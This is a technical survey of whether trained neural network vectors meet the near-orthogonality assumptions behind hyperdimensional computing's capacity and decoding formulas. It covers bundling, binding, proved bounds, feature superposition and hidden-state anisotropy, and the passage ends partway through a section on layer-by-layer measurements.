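# Do trained network activations satisfy the near-orthogonality assumptions of hyperdimensional computing?

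## What does hyperdimensional computing assume about its vectors, and what in a network corresponds to them?

Hyperdimensional computing, also called vector symbolic architectures, is a family of methods that represent symbols as very long vectors and compute with them using simple arithmetic. These methods encode a set, pair, sequence or graph as a single vector of the same length as the vectors they combine. The approach began in cognitive psychology and neuroscience as a model of how a brain might handle symbols, and engineers have since adopted it to program low-power hardware that makes occasional errors.

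Trained neural networks also hold information in long vectors. A language model represents each piece of its input by several hundred to several thousand numbers, which seem to encode many facts at once. Hyperdimensional computing has formulas for how many items one vector can hold before reading them back fails. These formulas assume random vectors, which are nearly at right angles to one another. A network's vectors come from training, so only measurement can show whether they are similar enough to random ones for the formulas to apply.

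### Storing a set and a pair

Hyperdimensional computing represents each item with a hypervector, a vector of d components. In the most common variant, each component is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The system stores all N item vectors in a codebook because it needs them again to read items back.

Suppose the codebook contains the world's currencies and the task is to store the set {dollar, peso, krone}. Bundling does this by addition:

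s = dollar + peso + krone

To find out whether the set contains the dollar, take the dot product of s with the vector for dollar (multiply the two component by component and add up the results) and divide by d. The dot product of dollar with itself is d, since every component squares to 1. This leaves

s · dollar / d = 1 + (peso · dollar + krone · dollar) / d

If the three vectors were exactly orthogonal, the second term would vanish and the dollar would score 1, while the yen, which is not in the set, would score 0. Random vectors leave a small remainder called crosstalk, the error in reading one item that comes from the other items in the sum. At d = 10,000 its typical size is 0.014 for the dollar and 0.017 for the yen. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, accept an item if its score reaches 0.5, halfway between the two ideal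 scores, which leaves a wide margin here. Dot-product decoding computes this score for every vector in the codebook and keeps the vectors with high scores.

A plain sum records which items are present but not which ones belong together. Binding records this by combining two vectors into a third that is dissimilar to both. For vectors of +1 and −1, binding can be done by component-wise multiplication (written ⊙). For example, binding the role (1, −1, −1, 1) to the filler (−1, −1, 1, 1) gives (−1, 1, −1, 1). Multiplying this by the role again returns the filler, because each of the role's components squares to 1.

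Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Nanoscale Hardware*, illustrate the two operations together with a record about a country. A shortened version is

r = currency ⊙ dollar + capital ⊙ Washington

Multiplying r by the vector for currency gives dollar + currency ⊙ capital ⊙ Washington. The second term resembles no vector in the codebook and acts as crosstalk, so the codebook vector most similar to the result is dollar.

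### Why random vectors are nearly orthogonal

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics* (2018) derives its typical size for two random vectors x and y, each with d entries of +1 or −1. Both vectors have length √d, so the cosine is the sum of the d products xᵢyᵢ, divided by d. Each product is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. The products are independent, so their sum has variance d. Dividing the sum by d divides its variance by d², so the cosine has variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d.

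*Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) derives the same variance without assuming coin tosses, for any random unit vectors whose distribution stays the same when one swaps coordinates or flips their signs. The squared components of a unit vector sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d, and the sign symmetry makes the products of different components average zero. For vectors spread uniformly over all directions, the distribution of the cosine is close to a normal curve, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that over 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within three standard deviations of zero.

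| Dimension d | Typical cosine, 1/√d | Typical deviation from 90° | Three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | 2.1° | ±0.108 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.9° | ±0.047 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.6° | ±0.030 |

Hyperdimensional computing customarily uses vectors of about 10,000 components. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) points out that at that size, the angle between two random vectors is almost certain to lie within 5 degrees of a right angle. A difference of 5 degrees would be nearly nine standard deviations from the mean. The smallest GPT-2 model has vectors of 768 components, and many language models with seven or eight billion parameters have vectors of 4,096.

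In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) built a codebook of 2,996 random vectors of +1 and −1 with d = 4,096. They reported an average pairwise cosine of 0 ± 0.02, close to the spread of 0.016 that the formula predicts.

An average can be small even when a few pairs are far from orthogonal, so the theory also uses the incoherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two different vectors in the codebook. For random ±1 vectors, Thomas and colleagues bound the probability that any pair reaches a given μ by N² exp(−μ²d/2). For the 2,996-vector codebook and μ = 0.1, the bound is about 1%. The exponential also explains why a space can hold so many nearly orthogonal vectors. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly orthogonal vectors, but by the same bound, a set of 10¹⁷ random ones has at least a 97% chance of containing no pair with an absolute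 cosine above 0.2.

### Four assumptions inside the word "random"

The assumption that the vectors are random combines several conditions. Learned vectors can satisfy some of these and break others, and the damage depends on which ones they break.

One condition is that the vectors, taken together, are centred on zero and isotropic, meaning equally spread in every direction. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives near-orthogonality for coordinates that are independent, have zero mean and have finite variance, and notes that the weak cosines appear only after dominant mean effects are removed. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) shows how much the mean matters. If every component is uniformly distributed between two numbers s and t, the cosine of two independent vectors tends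 to ¾(1 + st/(s² + st + t²)) as the dimension d grows. The limit is 0 for components between −1 and 1, but 0.75 for components between 0 and 1, because the vectors then share a mean direction, (1, 1, …, 1), which raises every pairwise cosine.

Unequal variance across directions increases the typical size of the cosines between vectors but leaves their average at zero. If centred vectors with 768 components vary in only 100 directions, equally in each, the typical cosine has size 1/√100 = 0.1, compared with 0.036 when they vary equally in all 768. The typical size depends on the effective dimension, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), where Σ is the covariance matrix. The effective dimension is 100 in this example, and it equals the number of components, d, when variance is spread evenly over all directions.

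The proof by Thomas and colleagues also requires the vectors to be independent. It holds one codeword fixed and treats the other as a fresh random draw, so the first must carry no information about the second. Training doesn't guarantee this, since placing the vectors for "cat" and "dog" near each other can be useful for a network's task. A codebook can look isotropic and still violate independence. For example, if 1,000 vectors form 500 pairs of near-twins, with a cosine of 0.8 within each pair and 0 otherwise, the average cosine over all 499,500 pairings is only 0.0008. That average hides the problem, because μ is 0.8. Whenever the sum contains only one twin, the other still scores about 0.8 and passes the threshold of one half.

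The vectors should also have equal lengths (norms). Vectors of +1 and −1 have length exactly √d, and normally distributed vectors come close to it when d is large. In the proofs, this condition appears as a ratio κ, the smallest squared length divided by the largest, which multiplies the exponent of the bound. If the longest vector is five times as long as the shortest, κ is 1/25 and the same guarantee needs a dimension 25 times as large, other things being equal. In a sum of unit-length items, an item of length 5 contributes five times the usual crosstalk to every other reading. Cosine similarity divides out length, so it can't be used to detect this problem.

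The last condition is the easiest to overlook, because it concerns how the vectors are used together. Thomas and colleagues fix the set of K items first and only then draw the codewords, and their guarantee is that any one set chosen in this way decodes correctly with high probability. Which items end up in a sum therefore has nothing to do with how similar their vectors are. Without that, the errors stop cancelling. Suppose 20 items each have a cosine of size 0.05 with some absent item. If the signs are random, the total crosstalk is around 0.05 × √20 ≈ 0.22, safely under the threshold. If all 20 cosines are positive, it is 0.05 × 20 = 1.0, and the absent item scores as high as a present one should. The sizes of the cosines are the same in both cases. In a trained network, features that occur together in the data may well have acquired related directions, and then the second calculation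 is the relevant one. (A stricter theorem in the same work covers every possible set at once, at the cost of a far larger dimension.)

Kleyko and colleagues stress that representations need not always be pseudo-orthogonal, or nearly orthogonal. To represent a quantity such as temperature, a designer may deliberately give similar values similar vectors, and some systems learn their hypervectors from data. Schlegel and colleagues likewise treat encoding real-world data, such as the output of an image network, as an ordinary way to obtain a hypervector. They reserve random draws for basic symbols with no known relation to each other. A system with correlated vectors may work well for its purpose, but the standard estimate of how much it can store assumes near-orthogonality and so no longer applies automatically.

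### What a network has in place of items

Most of the relevant research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token's embedding, a learned column of d numbers, in an embedding matrix that has one column per vocabulary item. Each layer then produces one vector per token, called the hidden state. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this vector as h, with one index for the position in the text and one for the layer. After the last layer, a second matrix, the unembedding, turns the hidden state into one score per vocabulary item.

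Two steps of this procedure resemble operations in hyperdimensional computing. The final scores are dot products of a hidden state with every row of the unembedding matrix, which is the same arithmetic as dot-product decoding with the vocabulary as codebook. Hidden states are also sums. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward part, which works on each position separately. The network adds the output of each part to the existing vector, so in a model with 32 layers the last hidden state is the token embedding plus 64 further vectors.

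The items could also be feature directions rather than those 64 vectors. A feature direction is a direction in the space of hidden states that stands for one property of the input, such as the text being in French or the subject of the sentence being a chef. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent, usually have this finer decomposition in mind, in which a hidden state is the sum of the directions of all the features present. Since there seem to be many more useful properties than dimensions, they suppose that networks store them in superposition, along directions that cannot all be orthogonal. That is very close to a bundle of hypervectors, which is why people use the capacity formulas.

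Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that much interpretability work assumes, often without saying so, that a representation is a sum of concept vectors, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. They think this is too weak, because a plain sum of the concepts 2, 1 and 7 cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. They propose tensor product representations, an older relative of hyperdimensional binding in which each role vector is multiplied by its filler vector and the products are summed. To test this, they trained a small encoder to predict a model's hidden state at the full stop of sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", given the three pairs of role and filler. The encoder captured over 60% of the variance for three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B) and over 90% for three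 models built to produce sentence embeddings.

They then built several standard tools from such encoders without training the tools separately. These included the linear probe, a classifier that reads a property off the hidden state by a weighted sum, and activation patching, which swaps part of one computation into another to see what changes. The constructed versions did about as well as the usual ones, and for patching the correlation between the two was above 0.999 in all three language models. This is good evidence that sums of bound pairs describe the hidden states in that setting. But the setting is narrow, with 77 occupations, five verbs and one sentence frame, and they specified the roles by hand.

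According to a footnote in the paper, its method for recovering a filler is guaranteed to work whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Even two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 are linearly independent. The method uses a vector computed to cancel the other roles, whereas dot-product decoding uses the item's own vector. A network can therefore have decodable additive structure even if its item vectors are far from orthogonal.

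Some work combining hyperdimensional computing with language models provides less evidence about near-orthogonality in trained activations than it might seem to. Bronzini and colleagues use hypervectors to read concepts out of language models, but they drew the random codebook themselves and trained an encoder to translate hidden states into it, so the near-orthogonality is a property of the probe. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025), which builds a programming language out of hypervectors, suggests that transformer states "may be made to behave" as sums of atomic symbols, but the example it cites is a transformer trained to have decomposable states.

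### Attention as binding

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026; first posted December 2025) gives the fullest statement of the analogy. In the attention part of a layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector from each hidden state. It takes the dot products of the query at one position with the keys at all accessible positions, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to sum the values. Dhayalkar reads queries and keys as roles, values as fillers, the weights as a soft form of unbinding, and the running sum across layers as a bundle of many bound pairs.

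Part of this describes the architecture, which does contain the dot products, the weighted sum and the addition from layer to layer. The claim that a key encodes something like "subject" and a value something like "chef" is an interpretation that would need checking head by head. The word "binding" is also a stretch. In hyperdimensional computing, binding combines a role and a filler into a new vector, which then goes into the sum. Attention keeps keys and values in separate lists, matches them by position, and outputs a mixture of values only, with no key multiplied into it. Something like a bound pair may still form in a hidden state, as Zhang and McCoy's experiments suggest, but the attention formula alone does not establish this.

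Dhayalkar is open about the distance between the two. He says that attention comes closest to the ideal when the keys are near-orthogonal, the weights concentrate on few tokens and normalisation keeps the geometry consistent, and he concedes that learned embeddings and keys "are not perfectly orthogonal". How far they depart from it he does not measure. The paper proposes ways to quantify the resemblance and leaves their use to others, so near-orthogonality enters it as a condition for the analogy to hold, with no finding either way. (An earlier study of GPT-2 by Knittel and co-authors comes closer to an empirical test.)

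### Item vectors and sums

Hyperdimensional computing requires the item vectors in its codebook to be nearly orthogonal, but not their sums. Under the additive picture, a network's hidden state is a sum, so whether hidden states are nearly orthogonal is a separate question from whether the vectors that make them up are.

A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Let a, b, c and g be four vectors of length 1 that are exactly orthogonal, and form two hidden states:

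h₁ = a + b + c

h₂ = a + b + g

Their dot product is a·a + b·b = 2, since all other terms are zero. Each has length √3, so their cosine is 2/3 ≈ 0.67. The two states are very similar even though every pair of ingredients has a cosine of 0. They can also be read perfectly. For example, the dot product of h₁ is 1 with each of a, b and c, and 0 with g.

The same happens at realistic sizes. With d = 4,096 and random unit vectors, two sums of ten items that share eight have a cosine of about 0.80, plus or minus 0.02. Someone who mistook the sums for individual items would compare 0.80 with the 0.016 expected for random items and conclude that near-orthogonality had failed by about fifty standard deviations. Thomas and colleagues state the general rule: for items of equal length, the dot product of two sums, divided by the squared length of one item, equals the number of shared items, with an error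 of at most μ times the product of the two set sizes. Hyperdimensional systems rely on this property. *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) builds word vectors as sums of random feature vectors so that the cosine of two words measures the fraction of features they share.

Two hidden states can have a high cosine even if they share only one strong component. Let a, b and m be mutually orthogonal unit vectors, and take h₁ = 3m + a and h₂ = 3m + b. Their cosine is 9/10. If every hidden state in a network contains such a component, all of them will look alike, even though a and b are still orthogonal. When a state is compared with the codebook, m spuriously raises the score of any item vector that has a positive dot product with it, but doesn't affect item vectors orthogonal to it.

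We also can't infer much about the items from low similarity between hidden states. If we draw two sets of three items from the 1,000 vectors in the near-twin codebook, the sets will rarely share an item or split a pair between them. Their sums will therefore usually have a cosine near zero, even though the codebook is unsafe for decoding.

In other uses, a hidden state does serve as an item. An engineer may use an image network's internal vectors as hypervectors and bundle or bind them, as Schlegel and colleagues do with images of places for robot navigation, or may average the hidden states of many sentences into one memory vector. The hidden states are then the codebook, so their similarity to one another matters directly.

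The candidates for the codebook in a trained network are token embeddings, feature directions, and the weight vectors that the network compares its hidden states with, such as the rows of the unembedding matrix. Anyone with the model's files can compute the cosines between its embeddings or weight vectors directly. Feature directions aren't listed in any file, so researchers have to estimate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a long list. The angles between the estimated directions therefore depend partly on how the autoencoder was trained.

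## How do capacity and decoding estimates depend on near-orthogonality?

Capacity estimates turn the angles between item vectors into a limit on how many items one sum can hold. Take K different vectors x₁, …, x_K from a codebook, all of length 1, and let s be their sum. Dot-product decoding gives the stored item x₁ the score

x₁ · s = 1 + (x₁ · x₂ + … + x₁ · x_K)

The terms in brackets are the crosstalk. The score of an item outside the sum has K such terms and no 1. All vectors have length 1, so each term is a cosine, and near-orthogonality affects the estimates only through the sums of these cosines.

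Such a sum is much smaller when positive and negative cosines cancel, as the earlier example of 20 items with cosines of 0.05 showed. The available guarantees differ mainly in whether they assume this cancellation.

### A guarantee for every set

The stricter theorem of Thomas and colleagues does not rely on crosstalk terms canceling. If no two codebook vectors have a cosine larger than μ in absolute value, the crosstalk from K items is at most Kμ. Stored items then score at least 1 − Kμ and absent ones at most Kμ, so a threshold of ½ separates them whenever Kμ < ½. This part of the proof uses no probability, so it applies to any list of vectors of equal norm, including one taken from a trained network, once μ is known.

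Randomness enters in the next step, through the bound N² exp(−μ²d/2) on the probability that any pair in a random codebook reaches a cosine of size μ. With μ = 1/(2K) and an accepted failure probability δ, the requirement becomes

d ≥ 8K² ln(N²/δ)

The number of items K therefore grows only as √(d/ln N), so doubling K requires about four times the dimension d. Enlarging the codebook requires a much smaller increase in dimension, because N appears inside a logarithm.

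Vectors need not be fully independent to be nearly orthogonal. In *Linear Codes for Hyperdimensional Computing*, Raviv (2024) builds a codebook from a few random ±1 vectors and all their component-wise products, so fifteen vectors determine all 32,768 codewords. Raviv shows that such a codebook still satisfies the incoherence condition, and with a better probability bound than independent draws. The bound is better because the product of two codewords is also a codeword, so the about N²/2 pairs of N codewords share only N − 1 different cosines, and fewer values have to be small.

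### A guarantee for one given set

Thomas and colleagues call the restriction to K far below √d unappealing. They remove it by using a weaker guarantee, which applies to one set fixed before the codebook is randomly drawn.

For ±1 vectors the argument is short. Written out in components, the score of an absent item is a sum of Kd products, each +1 or −1, divided by d. Because the codewords are independent, these products behave like Kd independent coin tosses. The probability that their sum is large enough to give a score of size ½ is at most 2 exp(−d/(8K)). There are fewer than N absent items, so the probability that any of them reaches the threshold is at most 2N exp(−d/(8K)), and it is enough to have

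d ≥ 8K ln(2N/δ)

The K² of the earlier requirement has become K. (Stored items can also fall below the threshold, but there are only K of them, so they add little to the failure probability.)

This proof uses randomness in the coin-toss step, which assumes that the signs of the crosstalk terms are unrelated. The guarantee for every set did not need that assumption. In Raviv's codebooks, any two codewords are independent but larger groups are not, so the coin-toss argument does not apply to them as it stands.

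### The Gaussian theory

Both theorems give bounds, which can be far from the actual values. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) instead estimates the accuracy itself. A score is a sum of d independent terms, one per component, so its distribution is approximately normal for large d. Scaled as above, an absent item's score has mean 0 and standard deviation √(K/d), and a stored item's score has mean 1 and nearly the same standard deviation.

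Their main task is to store a sequence. At each step the memory vector is multiplied by a fixed matrix that preserves lengths, such as a reshuffling of the components, and the next token's hypervector is added. To read the token at some position, one undoes the right number of multiplications and picks the codeword with the highest score. The answer is correct if the right token outscores all N − 1 others, which for large K has probability

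p = ∫ φ(h) [Φ(h + √(d/K))]^(N−1) dh

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The variable h is the crosstalk on the right token, in units of the spread. The expression in brackets is the probability that one particular wrong token scores lower, and the exponent requires this of all of them. Accuracy thus depends on only two quantities, the ratio d/K and the codebook size N.

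The derivation requires all components to come from the same distribution and to be independent, both within and between codewords. The matrix must also preserve their mean and variance, and repeated multiplication by it must take on the order of d steps to bring back a vector related to the original. Under these conditions, the formula matched simulations of several standard kinds of hypervector. Its variance expression omits terms that vanish only if the components average zero, so it doesn't cover a codebook with a shared mean direction. Frady and colleagues therefore overstate its scope when they write that it applies to any distribution of components.

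The same theory also gives capacity in bits. A token from a codebook of N tokens carries log₂ N bits, but less is recovered if some readings are wrong. The total recovered from a sequence peaks at nearly 0.4 bits per vector component for a codebook of 27 tokens and slightly over 0.5 for large codebooks. An earlier approximation by Tony Plate, who developed one of the first such architectures, gave about 0.11 for the 27-token codebook. His approximation is accurate only when errors are rare, but they are common at the peak. The peak capacity therefore doesn't show how many items a vector can hold if each must be read reliably.

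Frady and colleagues also tested whether training could improve on random codewords. They took a linear recurrent network with 1,000 neurons, kept its recurrent matrix fixed and random, and trained the vectors that write tokens into the memory and those that read them out. The input was a stream of random tokens from the alphabet of 27, with a reset after every 500, and the network had to output the token from a given number of steps back. During training, its accuracy rose to the curve predicted for random codewords but not above it. Training for too long lowered accuracy at the sequence lengths where errors were already frequent.

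This comparison uses a trained network, but its conditions favour the theory. The 27 token codewords alone could be exactly orthogonal in 1,000 dimensions, but the network also has to distinguish each token from the same token at other positions. That makes up to 27 × 500 = 13,500 vectors, which cannot all be orthogonal. Since the tokens were random, no pair occurred together more often than any other, and nothing in the data favoured making some vectors more similar than others. In text, many pairs do occur together more often than others. The result supports the view that random codewords are hard to beat for random data, but it doesn't show what a network does with structured data.

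### Fifty items from a codebook of 32,000

Suppose d = 4,096 and N = 32,000, roughly the dimensions of a mid-sized language model with a small vocabulary, and let the sum contain K = 50 random unit vectors. The standard deviation of the crosstalk is √(50/4,096) ≈ 0.11. The threshold of ½ is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean score of an absent item, and a normal variable exceeds that with probability 3.0 × 10⁻⁶. With 31,950 absent items, the expected number of false positives is 0.096, and the chance of at least one is about 9%. The chance that any of the 50 stored items falls below the threshold is about 1 in 8,000, mainly because there are far fewer of them.

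A guarantee that covers every set of items is much more restrictive. The codebook contains about 512 million pairs, and the largest of that many random cosines is typically six standard deviations from zero, or 0.094. The condition Kμ < ½ then allows at most five items. A codebook of Raviv's type and about the same size would have a largest cosine of around 0.065, which allows seven.

The true limit is not much higher than the proven five. For a typical codeword, the nine others most similar to it have cosines with it averaging 0.058. The sum of those nine gives the absent codeword a score of about 0.52, enough for it to be wrongly accepted as present. A sum of 50 randomly chosen codewords usually does not cause this error.

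At K = 50, the proved probability bound for one given set is 2N exp(−d/(8K)) ≈ 2.3, which guarantees nothing because it is above 1. The Gaussian estimate of the actual risk is about 9%. The following table compares the three approaches at a 1% risk of failure. In the first row, this is the risk of drawing a codebook that fails on some set. In the other two, it is the risk of a false positive.

| Estimate, for N = 32,000 | Largest K at d = 4,096 | Dimension needed for K = 50 |
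|---|---|---|
| Every set, proved bound | 4 | 507,000 |
| One given set, proved bound | 32 | 6,300 |
| One given set, Gaussian estimate | 41 | 5,000 |

The proved bound allows four items in the first row, while the typical largest cosine allows five. The bound is lower because it must hold for 99% of codebooks and because it overcounts pairs.

The decoding rule makes a difference as well. In the sequence task of Frady and colleagues, the right token does not have to clear a fixed threshold halfway up. It competes directly with the wrong ones, which score a full unit lower on average. The difference between two noisy scores has a spread √2 times as large, but the gap is twice as wide, so at K = 50 the margin is 6.4 standard deviations instead of 4.5. For the same d and N, their formula gives these values:

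| Sequence length K | Tokens read correctly | Bits recovered per component |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9998% | 0.18 |
| 100 | 98.5% | 0.36 |
| 150 | 85% | 0.45 |
| 200 | 65% | 0.43 |
| 400 | 19% | 0.20 |

The vector carries the most information at around 150 tokens, when the decoder misreads one in seven. All these figures assume the typical cosine of 1/64, or 0.016, between random vectors of this dimension. If the typical cosine were 0.05, still with random signs, the spread at K = 50 would rise from 0.11 to 0.35, and thousands of absent items would pass the threshold of ½.

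### Intersections, bound pairs and rounded sums

Testing whether one item belongs to a set is a special case of counting how many items two sets share. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2026) treats the general problem using the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result on random projections. Under this lemma, a suitably scaled random ±1 matrix preserves the length of any given vector to within a relative error ε, with failure probability δ, if the projection's dimension is of order ln(1/δ)/ε². Here the vector is a list of N zeros and ones that marks the members of a set, and its projection is the bundle.

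The lemma also implies that the dot product of the bundles for sets X and Y equals the number of items they share, with an error of at most ε√(|X||Y|). Rounding to the nearest whole number gives the exact count if this error is below ½, so ε must be of order 1/√(|X||Y|). Substituting that into the lemma gives a dimension of order P ln(M/δ) for M pairs of sets, where the product of the two set sizes in each pair is at most P. If Y is a single item, P is K, and the result has the same form as the one-set guarantee of Thomas and colleagues.

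Bound pairs need a separate proof because they are not independent even when the vectors that form them are. For random ±1 vectors a, b and c, the pairs a ⊙ b, b ⊙ c and a ⊙ c are nearly orthogonal to one another, but the product of the first two is exactly the third, since b ⊙ b is all ones. Clarkson and colleagues track such overlaps with a graph that links symbols bound together, and show that a dimension of order ln³(K/(εδ))/ε² preserves the length of a bundle of K bound pairs. Testing for one pair requires ε of order 1/√K, so although the dependence weakens the guarantee, the dimension still grows roughly in proportion to K, with additional logarithmic factors.

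Some hardware rounds every component of a bundle back to +1 or −1. If it rounds once, after adding all K vectors, each component of the result agrees with the corresponding component of any member with probability ½ plus a term of order 1/√K. Summed over all components, this excess over ½ is enough for membership tests when the dimension is of order K ln(N/δ). Rounding after each addition is far worse, because the first of r vectors then agrees with the result in only a fraction ½ + 1/2^r of the components, or 50.1% for r = 10.

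Clarkson and colleagues state these results as orders of growth without constants, so the results do not allow a calculation like the one for K = 50. They assume independent random sign vectors throughout and leave vectors with "semantic content" to future work. Embeddings learned from text have such content, so the bounds do not cover them.

### What a linear reader can recover

In the results so far, the decoder reads each item with the item's own vector, but a network can use a different vector for reading. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore ask how many dimensions are necessary when the representation vectors and the reading vectors can both be chosen freely. In their model, each of N features has a representation vector aᵢ, and the hidden state is the sum of these vectors weighted by the features' values. At most K features are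 active at a time, with values between −1 and 1. A probe vector bᵢ reads feature i by a dot product with the hidden state, and the reading must be within ε of the true value for every allowed combination of active features.

They compare this with sparse recovery, where the decoder may run any algorithm. The classical method searches all lists of feature values that reproduce the hidden state and selects the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With suitable representation vectors this recovers every combination of K features exactly, at a dimension of order K ln(N/K). Linear reading costs more:

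| Way of reading | Dimension, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Sparse recovery | K ln(N/K) is sufficient |
| Linear probes, upper bound | K² ln N is sufficient |
| Linear probes, lower bound | (K²/ln K) ln(N/K) is necessary |

The number of features can grow exponentially with the dimension under both sparse recovery and linear reading, but linear reading allows fewer to be active at once. With K active features, it needs a dimension nearly proportional to K² instead of K. Ignoring constants, the lower bound on the dimension for linear reading is K/ln K times what sparse recovery needs, or about 13 times for K = 50.

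For the upper bound, Garg and colleagues construct vectors that are nearly orthogonal. They represent features with random vectors, read each feature with its own vector, and choose the dimension so that no cosine between two different vectors exceeds ε/K. The crosstalk from K features then stays below ε, by the same argument that Thomas and colleagues use for their every-set guarantee.

The lower bound requires no assumption about the angles. Its proof starts from the table of dot products between all N probes and all N representation vectors. Accurate reading requires diagonal entries close to 1, because each probe must respond to its own feature. The table's rank (the number of linearly independent rows) cannot exceed d. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features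 therefore contains a pair in which one feature disturbs the other's probe by more than ε/K. A counting argument then shows that at least 2K features each disturb the same probe by more than this amount. At least K of these disturbances have the same sign, so activating those K features together shifts the reading by more than ε.

No choice of linear probes can improve on the quadratic requirement in the guarantee for every set by more than logarithmic factors. For features that are either present or absent, Garg and colleagues derive the same lower bound when each probe only has to score above its own cutoff exactly when its feature is active. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function does not change the bound.

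The lower bound concerns the worst combination of K features, which may rarely or never occur in a network. If the network only has to handle typical combinations, and their crosstalk cancels as in the one-set guarantee, a dimension proportional to K can be enough for linear reading too. The theorem also requires N to exceed 5K³/ε². For K = 50 and ε = ½, that is 2.5 million features, so the theorem does not apply directly to the codebook of 32,000. Garg and colleagues consider this restriction minor because they are mainly interested in values of K no larger than about the logarithm of N.

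Their analysis also shows that features can be linearly readable without being nearly orthogonal. Suppose the vectors cᵢ, m and q all have length 1 and are mutually orthogonal. Represent feature i by aᵢ = cᵢ + 3m and read it with the probe bᵢ = cᵢ + 3q. Any two representation vectors have a cosine of 0.9 because they share the large component 3m. Yet bᵢ · aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ · aⱼ = 0 for different features, so the probes read every feature perfectly. Dot-product decoding with the aᵢ themselves would fail, since a single stored feature gives every absent one a score of 0.9 after scaling to unit length. With more features than dimensions, the cᵢ can only be nearly orthogonal, and the extra components then magnify the remaining cosines by a factor of up to 16. The proof compensates by using a dimension 256 times as large, but the required dimension still grows with K and N at the same rate.

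Linear reading can therefore still work when large cosines between feature directions rule out dot-product decoding. Linear reading requires each probe to be nearly orthogonal to the representation vectors of the other features. Those vectors need to be nearly orthogonal to one another only under further conditions. Garg and colleagues prove that if all representation and probe vectors have length at most 1, the cosines between different features must approach zero as the permitted error ε does. This result is weak at realistic errors. It limits the cosines to 0.15 for ε = 0.01 but only to 0.55 for ε = 0.1, and it sets no limit at ε = 0.1 if lengths of up to 1.5 are allowed.

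## Do hidden states point in unrelated directions?

The angles between a trained network's vectors determine which of these guarantees applies to it. Hidden states are the easiest vectors to collect, since running any text through a model produces thousands of them. The standard test averages the cosines between random pairs of hidden states from one layer, usually taken from unrelated texts. Isotropic vectors would have a mean cosine of zero. Researchers call a layer anisotropic when its vectors point in some directions more than others, and they usually infer this from a mean cosine well above zero.

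### What a mean cosine measures

Let u₁, …, uₙ be hidden states from one layer, each divided by its own length, and let m be their average. Multiplying out the squared length of m gives

‖m‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ · uⱼ

The right-hand side is the average cosine over all n² ordered pairs. These include n pairs of a state with itself, each with cosine 1, which have little effect on the average when n is large. The mean cosine c of the states is therefore the squared length of m, the mean of the normalised states, so a value well above zero always indicates a shared mean direction. On average, a normalised state has a component of √c along this direction, and subtracting m leaves a remainder with squared length 1 − c. This remainder contains all the differences between states, and it makes up 15% of the squared length at c = 0.85 and 1% at c = 0.99.

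Published figures allow a rough check of this relation. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) ran 7,735 programs in 11 programming languages through three code models. They averaged each program's hidden states into one vector and measured the cosine similarity of the vectors in 10,000 random pairs at every layer. They also divided the length of the mean vector by the average length of the vectors, a ratio that equals √c if all the vectors have the same length. For CodeLlama-7B, the lowest mean cosine in any layer was 0.74 and the lowest ratio was 0.85, whose square is 0.72. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the lowest mean cosine was 0.84 and the lowest ratio was 0.92, whose square is 0.85.

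Averaging hidden states over a whole program raises the cosine, because the shared component remains while the differences between tokens partly cancel. If single-token states have a mean cosine c and are otherwise unrelated, averages of T such states have a mean cosine of c/(c + (1 − c)/T). With c = 0.5 and T = 100, this is 0.99. So the 0.94 to 0.98 that Diera and colleagues found across the layers of StarEncoder, their third model, may correspond to much lower cosines between single-token states.

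For random vectors, the mean cosine over many pairs is much closer to zero than the cosine of a single pair, which typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. With d = 4,096 and 5,000 random pairs, the mean would typically lie within about 0.0002 of zero.

### From GPT-2 to current models

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) was the first well-known layer-by-layer comparison. It covered ELMo, a recurrent network with two hidden layers, and BERT and GPT-2, transformers with twelve layers each. BERT learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides, while GPT-2 learns to predict the next token from the preceding text. Ethayarajh fed the models sentences from semantic similarity benchmarks and sampled 1,000 word occurrences to estimate the mean cosine between hidden states in each layer.

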